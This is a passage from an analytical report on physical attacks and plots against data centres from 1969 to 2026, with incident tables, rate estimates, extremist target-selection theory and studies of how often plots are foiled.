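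In the latest case, on 18 November, someone left a note threatening a shooting at QTS's data-centre campus in Fayetteville, Georgia. Construction stopped for a time, according to White-Stevens (2026), in *Written Threat Prompts Evacuation at QTS Construction Site in Fayetteville*. WSB-TV's *Shooting threat called in at Georgia data center facility* (2026) quotes the decision to "partially evacuate the campus", and Focal News' *Fayetteville police probe shooting threat found at QTS data center* (2026) adds that police found no active threat. The motive is unknown. Because a large building site employs many people, the threat could have come from a quarrel at work as easily as from hostility to data centres.

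Two fires in 2026 fall just outside the definition. In April, anarchists attacked the building site of a new technology centre at the Sant'Anna School, a university in Pisa, but the centre is a research building, not a data centre. On 23 September, arsonists attacked a ground station in Poland for the satellite internet service Starlink. DCD's *Turkish police make 85 arrests over last month's arson attack* describes a large investigation. The station handles communications rather than computing, so the attack would not count even if no government was involved.

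None of the year's other violence hit a computing site. Much of it was aimed at power lines, such as those in Berlin in January, or at people, including a city councillor in Indianapolis and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

### The full list

The table includes cases that do not count towards the totals, so that readers who disagree with a choice can recalculate them. Plots and threats have no severity level because the scale covers only attacks.

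| Date | Place | Actor | Stage reached | Severity level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 1969 | Montreal, university computer centre | Student occupiers | Attack | 3 |
| Aug 1970 | Madison, Wisconsin, Army Mathematics Research Center | Anti-war group | Attack | Not counted |
| 1976–78 | Italy, at least ten computer centres | Red Brigades, according to Campbell | Ten attacks | 2 |
| Apr–Dec 1980 | Toulouse and Paris areas, computer firms and an insurer | CLODO | Seven attacks, two of which failed | Five at 2, two at 1 |
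| Jan 1983 | Toulouse area, prefecture computer centre | CLODO | Attack | 2, possibly 3 |
| Oct 1983 | Toulouse, Sperry | CLODO | Attack | 2 |
| Dec 1983 | Near Toulouse, NCR | CLODO | Attack (vandalism) | 2 |
| 1984 | Belgium, Honeywell, Litton and Motorola | Fighting Communist Cells | Three attacks | Doubtful, not counted |
| Mar 1984 | White Plains, New York, IBM | United Freedom Front | Attack | Doubtful, not counted |
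| Reported 2007 | London, Telehouse | Cell allegedly linked to al-Qaeda | Alleged plot | – |
| Apr 2021 | Ashburn, Virginia, Amazon | Seth Pendley | Plot, foiled | – |
| Feb 2025 | Memphis, xAI | One man, charged | Alleged threat | – |
| Nov 2025 | Meudon, Equinix building site | Anarchist cell | Attack | 2, assuming some damage |
| Apr 2026 | Pisa, university technology centre | Anarchists | Attack | Not counted |
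| Jul 2026 | Amsterdam, Microsoft building site | Extinction Rebellion | Attack (arguably vandalism) | 1 |
| Sep 2026 | Montreal, Mila and another AI company | About ten unidentified people | Vandalism of offices | Not counted |
| Sep 2026 | Poland, Starlink ground station | Arsonists | Attack | Not counted |
| Nov 2026 | Amsterdam, planned Microsoft site | Several hundred activists | Protest | Not counted |
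| Nov 2026 | Fayetteville, Georgia, QTS | Unknown | Threat | – |

Because the levels are cumulative, the Montreal fire of 1969 appears under levels 1, 2 and 3.

| Period | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Plots | Threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969–79 | 11 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1980–89 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1990–2024 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2025 to Nov 2026 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
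| Total | 23 | 20 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Adding Sterling Hall and the four doubtful bombings of 1984 would raise the total to 28 attacks. No attack in the table is known to have put a working AI data centre out of service, even briefly. Attackers have destroyed computers, but they did so when an organisation might own only one.

### What the list misses

The list is certainly incomplete for the early decades, perhaps by a very large margin. Campbell wrote in 1988 that terrorists had attacked more than 600 computer facilities worldwide. The list has 21 attacks up to that year, so if Campbell was right, it includes fewer than one in 25 of them.

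But Campbell's figure probably rests on a loose definition. Campbell also cites repeated attacks on the Belfast Co-operative Society, a retailer. Bombs hit shops of all kinds in Belfast, and a bomb that destroyed a shop would also destroy its computer. Littleton repeats an even less believable claim that by 1989, 60% of conventional terrorist acts involved attacks on computers. Miller counted only five attacks on the information technology sector among 2,723 attacks in the United States.

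The totals are incomplete even compared with Miller's small figure. They include no American attack, and if the IBM bombing is one of Miller's five, four are still missing. Radicals also attacked computer centres at several American universities around 1970, and a search of campus newspapers would add those cases.

For recent years the gaps are probably smaller but harder to see, because many of the missing cases are in police files. According to the defence news site SOFX, the Northern Virginia Regional Intelligence Center, a police intelligence office in the region with the most data centres in the world, has warned that anti-government extremists did "pre-operational planning" against data centres. Pendley's is the only public case on the list that fits that description. If the warning concerns somebody else, at least one further plot never reached a court or the newspapers. However, "pre-operational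 planning" could cover anything from a serious conspiracy to someone taking photographs.

A researcher would also miss some attacks because of how databases label them. Lubrano notes that no comprehensive database of anti-technology violence exists, and that existing databases classify such attacks as left-wing, anarchist, environmentalist or right-wing. A search for attacks on data centres would therefore find only those whose descriptions mention the target. The list also relies heavily on English and French sources, which might never report a small fire at a server building in Brazil or Indonesia.

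Operators can hide small incidents far more easily than long shutdowns, so the absence of any recorded level 3 case since 1990 is better evidence that none happened than the absence of recorded level 1 cases from 1990 to 2024.

### Whether attacks are increasing

From 2007 to 2024, the list has two cases that were more than threats, Telehouse and Pendley, an average of one every nine years. It also has two from January 2025 to November 2026, Meudon and the July action in Amsterdam. At the earlier rate, the expected number of cases in those 23 months would have been about 0.2, and the chance of two or more about 2%.

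This seems to show a real increase, but the evidence is much weaker after allowing for growth in sites and reporting. If twice as many sites were at risk in the second period, the chance of seeing at least two cases at the earlier rate per site rises to about 7%. If news coverage had also doubled the share of cases that become public, the chance would be about 21%. Without the Amsterdam balloons, only Meudon remains, and at the earlier rate there would be at least one case about a fifth of the time even with no growth in sites or coverage. The period was also chosen because the cases fall in it, which makes a coincidence look less likely than it is.

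Nobody has a reliable figure for the growth in sites since 2007. The number of data centres of all kinds has probably not grown ninefold, as it would need to have done to explain the whole increase. The number of large AI sites has grown by much more, from almost none. Construction may be the best measure of exposure, because both recent attacks hit unfinished buildings, and the police alert in Fayetteville also concerned one. Only about a third of the American sites in Seets and Radde's figures were still in development. Two attacks are a tiny sample, but they are consistent with the idea that the building boom is producing the targets.

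Reporting of incidents has grown. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Emerge as Vulnerable Targets* (2026) says that the FBI has increased its contacts with data-centre owners and operators, who are now more likely to report incidents they would once have handled themselves. Local news also covers data centres far more closely than it did in 2015, when a note on a building site in Georgia would probably not have reached three news outlets.

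Threatening talk has risen more clearly than attacks. A Soufan Center analyst quoted in the Miami Herald dates a spike in threats against data-centre infrastructure and the people involved in it to early 2024. The Soufan Center monitored X and Reddit from July 2025 to July 2026 and found hundreds of posts and comments with threatening language. Explicit and credible threats were a small fraction of the opposition it recorded, and most direct threats of violence concerned infrastructure rather than people. General discussion of data centres surged in April 2026 and stayed high, but the threats came in short bursts. There were two attacks in the same twelve months, or one for every few hundred threatening posts, so the volume of threatening talk is a poor guide to the number of attacks.

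Police reports may further exaggerate the threat. According to Tom's Hardware, a leaked report appeared to put different ideologies, ordinary concerns about AI and online trolling into one category. A count of the entries in such files would show a steep rise in "anti-tech extremism", but some of those entries would be complaints about electricity bills.

Arrests are also a misleading sign of attacks on data centres. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes arrests of residents at public meetings and threats against local officials. The Miami Herald reports that hundreds of organisations in 42 states have formed to block data centres, and that speakers have been removed or arrested at hearings in at least six states. Threatening an official is a crime, but neither that nor refusing to leave a microphone is an attack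 on a data centre.

Per site, attacks are still rare. If Data Center Map's 11,102 sites were all at risk throughout the 23 months, their exposure was about 21,000 site-years. Two attacks give a rate of

2 ÷ 21,000 ≈ 0.0001 per site-year,

or about 0.09 per 1,000 sites a year. This is slightly below the ceiling of 0.13 for ideological attacks and plots against American substations. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the substation rate includes foiled plots and covers a country whose court records are easy to search, whereas the data-centre rate covers the whole world and whatever reached the news. If half of the small attacks on data centres go unreported, the true rate is nearer 0.2. With only two events, the statistical uncertainty is also large: a true rate anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.34 per 1,000 site-years would be compatible with them.

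## Why groups choose these targets or pass them over

Very few people who commit political violence have ever attacked a data centre. Whether that changes depends on what extremists think such an attack would achieve. Researchers have done much more to count attacks than to study what extremists expect from them. *Assessing Terrorist Motivations for Attacking Critical Infrastructure* (Ackerman, Abhayaratne and colleagues, 2007), a review funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, covered more than 150 sources and found only one comprehensive study of how terrorists select targets, a 1998 book by C. J. M. Drake.

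### How a group narrows its choice

In an article from the same year, Drake argues that ideology gives terrorists both a motive and a moral framework for judging others. Attackers see those who have broken its rules as guilty, and therefore as legitimate targets. The framework also lets them blame the victims, or somebody else, for the violence. The Earth Liberation Front considered the ski resort at Vail guilty of destroying wildlife habitat, but a neo-Nazi would have had no grievance against it.

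Ideology still leaves far more targets than any group could attack. According to Ackerman and colleagues, a group can attack only what its money, members and skills allow, and it usually avoids well-protected sites unless they are extraordinarily significant. Among the remaining targets, terrorists prefer places that are well known or do something important, because attacking them brings publicity or disruption. Wright (2017) treats government strategy as a constraint alongside ideology, since police pressure can prevent a group from attacking a target no matter how much it hates the owner.

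These steps need not happen in order, and Ackerman and colleagues criticise Drake's model for being too rigid about this. The Moro Islamic Liberation Front, an armed separatist group in the Philippines, attacked the power grid on the island of Mindanao in response to an army offensive against one of its camps. It also had examples to copy, because at least three other groups in the country had already attacked the grid.

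The scheme is plausible but largely untested. Its evidence includes a catalogue of 1,874 attacks on infrastructure between 1933 and 2004, but the catalogue omits attacks on other targets, so it cannot show why the attackers preferred infrastructure. In most cases the attackers are unknown. Still, none of the seven most active groups, which include the IRA and the Basque separatists of ETA, killed more than four people in any one of these attacks, so groups that often attack infrastructure seem to want disruption more than deaths.

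### Reasons to attack infrastructure

Some attackers want to coerce a company. British animal-rights extremists intimidated animal-testing laboratories and their suppliers so that other firms would refuse to deal with the laboratories. This works only if the attacks cost the company more than giving in would. A company that has committed billions of dollars to an AI campus would probably rebuild after a fire.

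Accelerationists hope that damage to one system will spread to others until society breaks down. In *The Cold War on Terrorism*, Riedman argues that terrorists lack the intelligence, manpower and coordination to cripple essential systems across a country, and that their past choice of targets doesn't suggest they are trying to. The accelerationist plots since 2020 show that one movement does have this intention, but Riedman's point about capability still holds, since none of those plots came anywhere near causing a national collapse.

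Insurgents often want to drain a government of money and authority, and al-Qaeda may have had a similar aim on a larger scale. *Exploring Terrorist Targeting Preferences* (Libicki, Chalk and Sisson, 2007), a study for the research organisation RAND, considered the hypothesis that al-Qaeda wanted to weaken the United States by damaging its economy. A competing hypothesis was that it wanted casualties, to frighten Americans into changing their policies. A data centre would be a reasonable target if the aim was economic damage, but a very poor one if the aim was casualties.

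A few attackers want money. In 1974 extortionists dynamited 14 transmission towers of the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal electricity agency in the north-western United States, and demanded $1 million. Downtime is expensive for data-centre operators, which could make them targets for extortion, but criminals can already extort them through cyberattacks without going near a building.

### What each kind of group wants

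Ackerman and colleagues predicted that the groups most likely to attack American infrastructure were Islamists with a global agenda, right-wing militias, and violent radical environmentalists, especially those opposed to technology. Nearly two decades on, the prediction has been moderately accurate. Far-right cases multiplied, but only after 2010, and the wave of environmentalist cases had already begun to collapse.

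**Environmental saboteurs** generally burn or break property and try not to hurt people. Their targets can shift from one industry to another, as when the Earth Liberation Front moved from logging to genetically modified crops on university farms. Moving on to data centres would be easy, since they use large amounts of electricity and water. But the saboteurs currently lack a network of experienced people like the one the FBI broke up in the 2000s.

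**Accelerationists** prefer to attack the power grid. Krill (2022), in *The Evolution of Critical Infrastructure Targeting by Violent Extremists*, summarised a study of 35 American cases since 2016 that involved white supremacists or jihadists. Energy was the target in 87% of the white supremacists' cases, probably because every other sector needs electricity. They also tend to see each attack as the first step in a longer campaign. For these aims, a data centre is second best. That could change if daily life depended on AI as heavily as on electricity, but attacking the grid would still affect both.

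**Jihadists** mostly want casualties. In the same study, they plotted against infrastructure more often than white supremacists did, but chose shops, government buildings and the emergency services. Asal finds in *The Softest of Targets* that ideology, specifically religion, is the decisive factor in whether a terrorist organisation starts attacking undefended civilians. Data centres have few staff for their size and no crowds, which is probably why there has been no known jihadist plot against one since the alleged Telehouse plot of 2007.

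**Insurgents** have some reason to spare infrastructure, because they and the people they claim to represent often use the same roads, electricity and telephones as the government. The Taliban pressed Afghan mobile-phone companies to switch off their masts at night and destroyed some that stayed on, but its own fighters used the network too. An insurgent group would have less reason to spare a foreign company's AI data centre if local people got little benefit from it.

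**Anarchists** are the most active group in Europe. According to Lubrano, left-wing and anarchist attacks made up 36% of completed, foiled and failed terrorist attacks reported to Europol for 2025, and they seldom cause casualties. The anarchists among these attackers think the state and a wealthy elite use technology to control everyone else, so they object to AI data centres as tools of surveillance, suppliers to armies and the property of large corporations. The cell that burned the building site in Meudon gave similar reasons.

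### Anti-technology extremism and its two tracks

Anti-technology extremism is support for violence to stop or destroy modern technology, and it appears across the groups above. *A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026) finds it mainly among insurrectionary anarchists, eco-extremists (who attack civilisation on behalf of wild nature) and eco-fascists. All three believe that technology forms one self-sustaining machine in which people are merely parts. The ideology's best-known adherent was Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who killed three people and injured 23 in bombings across the United States between 1978 and the mid-1990s. The most active eco-extremist network, Individualists Tending Towards the Wild, claimed 48 attacks after it emerged in Mexico in 2011, but has been much less active in recent years.

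The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* stresses that anti-tech extremism has no single organisation or ideology, and that a possible attacker might be a resident angry about a planning decision or a worker who blames automation for a lost job.

Lubrano describes two kinds of anti-technology violence. Attacks on people, such as executives and researchers, follow the old anarchist idea of "propaganda of the deed", in which a dramatic act is meant to inspire imitators. Attacks on infrastructure aim to stop the technological system by breaking the parts it most depends on. Those parts change as technology does, and AI has made data centres more important.

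Two attacks in April 2026 belong to the first track. On 6 April someone fired 13 shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data-centre project in his district, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Four days later a man threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Federal prosecutors charged a 20-year-old from Texas, who they say then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down and kill people inside. He was allegedly carrying a list of AI executives and investors. The courts had not yet ruled on either case when the Counter Extremism Project reviewed them.

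The attacks fit Lubrano's account to different degrees. The man accused of attacking Altman had allegedly written that he wanted to set an example for others, which is almost the definition of propaganda of the deed. He had reportedly taken inspiration from Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of murdering the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in 2024. The Indianapolis shooting looks more like a local dispute over one building, and nothing in the note suggests general hostility to technology.

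Neither attack removed any computing capacity. If attacks on executives and officials draw on the same few violent people as attacks on data centres, they might reduce the number of attempts on data centres. If a well-publicised attack instead recruits new attackers, both kinds of attack could become more common. There are too few cases to tell.

Lubrano expects both tracks to persist and thinks the strategy tends towards escalation. That is possible, but a trend is hard to show without a comprehensive database of these attacks. Escalation is not inevitable, since CLODO stopped in 1983 after its most destructive year and the Mexican network faded without achieving its aims.

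### Why data centres were rarely chosen, and what changed

When CLODO and the Italian groups attacked computers, the machines were rare and mostly belonged to governments and large companies. By the 1990s computers were in ordinary offices and homes, and a computer centre no longer stood for power in the same way. Data centres were anonymous buildings on industrial estates, and most people did not know where they were. Attacking one would often have had little visible effect, because operators could move important services to other sites. The extremist movements of those decades also had other enemies, such as abortion clinics, logging companies and the federal government.

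AI has changed several of these conditions. Counter Extremism Project notes that AI seems intangible and that data centres give it a physical location. Data centres have also become far more noticeable to their neighbours. The US Department of Energy reported that they used about 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023 and could use between 6.7% and 12% by 2028. The companies behind them are famous, and their leaders have said publicly that AI may eliminate many jobs or even endanger humanity. Someone who believes this may see destroying computing capacity as an end in itself, a motive that never applied to ordinary data centres.

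An academic analysis from April 2026 argues more broadly that AI is creating the conditions in which political violence has historically started. It groups grievances into three areas: the economy (lost jobs, concentrated wealth and higher bills), the state (surveillance, warfare and failure to regulate) and personal life (isolation, or harm from a chatbot). In all three, people are harmed but can't identify anyone who decided to harm them. The analysis calls this an "accountability gap" and argues that people then direct their anger at whatever is visible, such as an executive, a councillor or a building. Rapid change makes this worse, because courts, regulators and welfare systems adapt slowly and people conclude that peaceful complaint is useless.

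The theory explains fairly well why data centres attract so much anger, but it is little help in predicting how often they will be attacked. Hundreds of millions of people have such grievances, and only a handful have allegedly acted on them. The analysis allows for this by treating grievance as necessary for the violence but not sufficient. It doesn't test the theory against a dataset.

In 2020, false claims that 5G spread COVID-19 led people to destroy about 90 phone masts in the United Kingdom. This shows that a new grievance can produce dozens of attacks within months, even without an organisation. But masts are numerous and mostly stand alone, whereas a data centre usually has staff and guards. The 5G attacks are therefore better evidence of how quickly people can turn to sabotage than of how many would choose a data centre.

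### Opposition, threats and police reports

The Soufan Center cites a Gallup poll in which seven in ten Americans, or roughly 190 million adults, opposed building AI data centres in their area. Nearly all of those who act on their opposition do so lawfully. New York has imposed a statewide moratorium on the largest data centres, and voters in Monterey Park, California, banned them permanently. The research firm Data Center Watch counted $98 billion of projects that opponents blocked or delayed between March and June 2025. No arsonist has blocked or delayed projects on that scale, so a person who only wants to stop one project has little reason to turn to violence, at least while the lawful route is working.

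Protests can still escalate. Tom's Hardware's *Hundreds arrested after Microsoft data center protest turns violent* describes a Dutch protest at which police made mass arrests and seized break-in tools. It would count as an attack only if protesters broke equipment on the site.

The Soufan Center's year of monitoring also gives the most detailed view of what opponents say online. Its researchers collected posts with a search query, partly by automated scraping and partly by hand. Most complaints concerned electricity and water, and only a small fraction of the posts were threats. Many of the threats used words such as "fire" or "kill" about data centres in general, without naming a place or a person, and the researchers judged these mostly not credible. The method is limited because it covers only two public platforms, and people planning an attack may say nothing there.

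Online threats may be a poor guide to what people attack, as well as to how often they attack. Most of the violent threats in the Soufan Center's data concerned infrastructure, but the targets in two cases in 2026 were people. In May the treasurer of Saline Township, Michigan, where a contested data centre was under construction, resigned, citing death threats. In June the authorities disrupted an alleged plot to kill senior officials at a White House event, and the motives reportedly included data centres' use of water.

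Approval of violence is also a poor predictor of attacks. In an Emerson College poll in December 2024, 41% of voters aged 18 to 29 called the killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive completely or somewhat acceptable, but very few of them have attacked anyone. Lubrano reports that a man whom Italian police arrested in April 2026 for allegedly preparing attacks ran an extremist Instagram account with more than 200,000 followers.

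Attackers are so rare that it is very difficult to predict from online posts who will become one. Suppose, as an invented example, that 500 people post threats, that one of them will carry out an attack, and that police have a screening method that is right 95% of the time. It will probably flag the attacker, but also about 25 of the other 499. If police applied it to all 190 million opponents, it would flag more than nine million innocent people. The Counter Extremism Project therefore recommends looking for signs of preparation, such as a specific target, reconnaissance and the means to attack, instead of opposition to AI.

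Critics say that the police have not kept to that distinction. *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026) describes a bulletin, obtained by the reporters, that a police intelligence-sharing office in Philadelphia issued in December 2025. The bulletin warned that violent extremists were "likely interested" in targeting AI data centres, but acknowledged having no specific information about such plans in the area. Its evidence included a comment about burning down data centres, a Facebook meme and references to the war against machines in the novel *Dune*. It also listed disruptive but constitutionally protected protest as an indicator of risk. A civil-rights lawyer told the reporters that these were legitimate political concerns.

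The police can reasonably reply that a bulletin is meant to warn before a plot exists, and that the office could not know which comment was serious. But a warning based on memes is nearly useless as evidence of how often plots occur, and no estimate should count it as a plot.

In June 2026 national Republican lawmakers went further and asked the FBI to investigate whether opposition to data centres was a Chinese influence campaign, but *Republicans call on FBI to investigate anti-datacenter sentiment as a Chinese psyop* (Collins, 2026) reports that Republicans lead 55% of that opposition. In September the Justice Department warned that people who further a foreign power's goals at public demonstrations must notify the government or risk prosecution, according to *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”* (Klippenstein, 2026). Klippenstein, a journalist critical of the policy, thinks the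 warning was aimed at opponents of AI, although it named no particular protests.

Lubrano and the April analysis both argue that treating critics as extremists could cause violence by convincing people that peaceful opposition is pointless. The best evidence comes from the anti-nuclear movements of the 1970s and 1980s, when governments that negotiated early avoided the worst escalation. This evidence is only suggestive, because those governments may have faced less militant opponents to begin with.

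### Who could raise the rate

European anarchists are the most likely to raise the number of attempts soon. They already attack property often, they have a reason to hate AI data centres, and one cell has burned a building site. If they aimed even a few more attacks at data centres each year, the worldwide total, now about one a year, would multiply.

A revived environmental movement could have a larger effect, but there is little sign of one yet. The 1990s wave produced about six attacks and plots a year in the United States across all its targets. A movement of the same size that concentrated on data centres would by itself raise the worldwide rate about sixfold.

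Lone attackers are harder to forecast because they don't need a movement behind them. In September 2026 German police arrested a 48-year-old man with explosives after a series of attacks on the power grid. Associated Press' *Police arrest suspect in Germany power grid attacks after dayslong search* (2026) reports that officials at first could not rule out a foreign government's involvement. If the man is guilty, one person caused a national alarm. In the United States the people most likely to act alone are probably those angry about a local data centre project, and so far they have threatened or attacked officials more than buildings.

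People who believe that AI will cause human extinction have the most direct reason to destroy AI compute, but they are few, and the organisations that campaign on the issue reject violence. According to The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026), the man accused of attacking Altman had joined a group that wants to pause AI development, and the group distanced itself from the attack. Jihadists and accelerationists would have to change which targets they prefer before they added much to the rate of attacks. Insurgents are a threat mainly where companies build near a conflict.

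Better protection would probably divert some attackers to easier targets. After airports introduced metal detectors in 1973, hijackings fell sharply, but kidnappings and assassinations rose, and part of the increase may have come from groups that would otherwise have hijacked aircraft. The April analysis suggests that as executives and large AI campuses become better protected, violence will similarly move towards people and places with less security, including local politicians. The Soufan Center says its monitoring already shows hostility moving towards local officials.

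How far security diverts attackers to other targets depends on their motive. An anarchist who wants to make a statement can send much the same message by burning a half-built data centre, an office or a car dealership. Someone who wants to stop the training of an AI model doesn't have that choice, because only a small number of campuses do that work. The largest has just 3% of the world's AI compute. If an attacker with this aim finds the campuses too well protected, they may give up or attack a person instead. Diversion would therefore tend to raise the number of small attacks on the AI industry and reduce the share of attacks that threaten a large amount of compute.

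## How many plots are stopped and how many attacks succeed

About four in five known plots to kill large numbers of people in the United States fail, usually because somebody stops them. Arsonists who only want to burn property usually succeed. A plot against a data centre could be of either type, so the share that succeeds depends on who is behind it and on what counts as success.

### What counts as success

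In 1998 the Earth Liberation Front set fire to the Vail ski resort to stop it from expanding. The fire did a lot of damage, but the resort rebuilt and expanded anyway. An analyst could call the attack a success because it was carried out or because it did damage, or a failure because it did not achieve its aim.

Estimating lost computing requires knowing whether an attack took place and whether it did damage. The attackers' aims matter less, although a campaign that achieves them may attract imitators.

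The best-known figures on success come from the Global Terrorism Database, run by the START centre at the University of Maryland, and they mostly measure whether an attack took place. START's *Global Terrorism Database Codebook* (2021) defines success by "the tangible effects of the attack", not the attackers' larger goals. A bombing succeeds if the bomb explodes, even if it misses its target. An arson or an act of sabotage succeeds if it does any damage to the site. Only an assassination has to achieve what the attacker intended, which is the target's death.

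*Global Terrorism 1970–2017*, an anonymous online analysis of 181,691 incidents, reports that 88.9% of the database's attacks in that period succeeded by these definitions. The analysis wrongly describes success as achieving the attacker's objective, which is not how the codebook defines it. The figure is also a poor guide to peaceful countries, since more than a third of the incidents were in the Middle East. Attacks in North America are less likely than those elsewhere to count as successes.

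The rate is so high mainly because of the "out the door" rule, which excludes a plot from the database unless the attackers have left to carry it out. For example, if 100 groups planned bombings, police arrested 80 of them at the planning stage, and 18 of the remaining 20 bombs exploded, the database would show a success rate of 90%, although only 18% of the plots led to an explosion.

### Studies that count foiled plots

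A few researchers have tried to count the plots that never reached the "out the door" stage. The most careful attempt is START's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017), by Martha Crenshaw, Erik Dahl and Margaret Wilson, which used news reports and government documents to find 121 jihadist plots against the United States between 1993 and 2017. A plot "failed" if the plotters made a mistake or changed their minds, and was "foiled" if someone else intervened. A plot could be both, and could also partly succeed, for example if one of several planned attacks went ahead.

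Of the 121 plots, 15 succeeded completely and ten in part, so 21% had at least some success. 82% were at least partly foiled. Only six failed entirely through the plotters' own doing, but plots that people quietly abandon rarely become public, and there may be many of those.

*Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood and colleagues, 2011) found 86 plots of all ideologies against American targets from 1999 to 2009. The plotters carried out 18 (21%), and the authorities or others foiled the remaining 68. "Carried out" includes attacks that did no harm, such as the attempt to blow up an airliner on Christmas Day 2009, when the bomb did not detonate. *The Origins of America's Jihadists* (Jenkins, 2017) counted 86 jihadist plots and 22 attacks in the United States after September 2001. If the 86 plots don't include any of the 22 attacks, 20% of the attempts were carried out.

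The three studies agree closely, but they aren't independent, because they draw on many of the same jihadist cases. They also cover a particular sort of plot. Strom and colleagues included only plots meant to kill people or do catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure. Their search also found more than 135 attacks on property by animal-rights and environmental extremists, including arsons at building sites and vandalism of car dealerships, none of which had been foiled. They left these out, partly because so little information was available.

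Including those attacks raises the share that went ahead from 21% to 69%, or 153 of 221 attempts. Both figures are correct, but only the higher one includes the kind of attack that a French cell carried out at Meudon.

Federal court records show the same split between ideologies. *Sequencing Terrorists' Precursor Behaviors*, by Smith, Gruenewald and colleagues, covers 550 planned or completed incidents that led to federal indictments since 1980, of which 58% succeeded at least partly. The rate was 78% for environmental extremists, 76% for the far left, 60% for the far right and about 25% for jihadists.

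| Source | Cases | Share that got through or succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| START | 121 jihadist plots, 1993–2017 | 21%, at least in part |
| Jenkins | 108 jihadist plots and attacks since September 2001 | 20% |
| Strom and colleagues | 86 plots to kill or do catastrophic damage, 1999–2009 | 21% |
| The same, with the property attacks added | At least 221 | About 69% |
| Smith and colleagues | 550 incidents in federal court records, 1980–2016 | 58%, at least in part |
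| *Global Terrorism 1970–2017* | 181,691 attacks already under way, worldwide | 89% |

The last row is the least useful for data centres, because it leaves out every plot that the authorities stopped early.

### How each kind of list misleads

Court records cover only the people police caught, and incident lists cover only the attacks that nobody prevented, so both can misstate the share of attempts that go ahead. Suppose extremists make 100 attempts. Police foil 30 and charge the plotters, and the other 70 go ahead, so the true share is 70%. If detectives later solve 14 of those 70, a list from court records would contain 44 cases, of which 14, or 32%, went ahead. A list of incidents would contain 70 cases, all of which went ahead.

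*Mayhem, Murder, and Misdirection* (Krill and Clifford, 2022) is based on court records and is the full study behind the 35 infrastructure cases that Krill summarised. It covers 94 people whom federal prosecutors charged with planning or carrying out extremist violence between January 2016 and August 2022, of whom 55 were white supremacists and 39 were jihadists. Sixteen of the white supremacists and 19 of the jihadists had considered attacking infrastructure. Thirteen of the white supremacists had targets in the energy sector, and 11 of those 13 were charged in 2020 or later.

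That is good evidence that white supremacists became more interested in the power grid, or at least that the FBI caught more of them, but it doesn't show how often such plots succeed. As Krill and Clifford point out, their sample excludes attackers who died, those who faced only state charges and those who were never arrested. It also excludes anarchists and environmental extremists, who matter most for data centres. The sample counts people, so a plot with three members appears three times.

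Lists of completed attacks, by contrast, understate how many attacks are attempted. *Countering Terrorism*, a book on American policy, calls completed attacks the tip of the iceberg because a large number of jihadist attempts in the United States fail or are foiled.

Foiled plots can be overcounted too. Dahl (2011) notes in *The Plots that Failed* that groups which study federal prosecutions think the government has exaggerated how many plots it stopped. Some plotters might never have become dangerous without an undercover agent's help. In the START data, 12 plots that the authorities knew about from an early stage ran until the plotters tried to act, mostly with fake weapons supplied by undercover officers. But even if half of the 96 START plots without any success were never real threats, the share that at least partly succeeded would rise only from 21% to 34%. Foiled plots can also be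 undercounted, because public lists omit those that agencies stopped in secret.

### Four cases

In February 2023 the FBI arrested two people over a neo-Nazi plan to attack five electrical substations around Baltimore, before any were damaged. One of them, Brandon Russell, was already in Krill and Clifford's data. He had founded the neo-Nazi group Atomwaffen Division and received a five-year sentence after police found explosives in his Florida home in 2017. Before the Baltimore arrests, he had been talking to an FBI informant for months. Courts sentenced him to 20 years in prison and his partner to 18.

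Two other attacks on the grid went ahead. In April 2013 somebody shot at the Metcalf substation in California and did about $15 million of damage, but the utility rerouted power and avoided a major blackout. The December 2022 shootings in Moore County, North Carolina, caused a long blackout. Police have announced no arrests in either case, so nobody knows what the attackers wanted or whether they achieved it.

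The Vail arson falls in between. The cell responsible, known as "the Family", had more than twenty members and set about twenty fires between 1996 and 2001. Police foiled almost none of them. Investigators made the first major arrests of Operation Backfire only in December 2005, after a former member began cooperating.

| Case | Went ahead? | Damage? | Aim achieved? | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
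| Baltimore plot, 2023 | No | None | No | Before the attack |
| Metcalf, 2013 | Yes | About $15 million | Unknown | None |
| Moore County, 2022 | Yes | 45,000 people without power | Unknown | None |
| Vail, 1998 | Yes | About $12 million | No | About seven years later |

Federal court records leave out unsolved attacks. A list of cases compiled today would include Baltimore and Vail but not Metcalf or Moore County, and one compiled in 2004 would have left out Vail too. Success rates based on court records therefore tend to rise as detectives solve old cases. The 78% success rate that Smith and colleagues found for environmental extremists is probably too low, because many of the extremists' arsons remain unsolved.

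The arrests came too late to prevent the fires, but they probably helped to end the environmental wave. For a forecast, this means that policing may reduce the number of attempts in later years even if it foils few attacks at the time.

### How plots come to light

The authorities learned of most foiled plots through other people. In 12 of the 68 plots that Strom and colleagues examined, the first clue came when a plotter asked an undercover agent or an informant for help. In another 12, it was a tip from the public about a specific plot. Police discovered nearly one in five while investigating what looked like ordinary crime. In the START data, surveillance and informants account for about 65% of the foiled plots, and tips from the community or family for another 17%. Dahl similarly concluded that precise information from local, domestic work stops most plots.

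Looking for weapons or recruits is therefore risky for plotters, because each person they approach may go to the police. Seth Pendley, the only person convicted of plotting against an American data centre, was caught this way, and so were the Baltimore plotters. A group planning a spectacular attack usually has to take this risk because it needs more help than it has.

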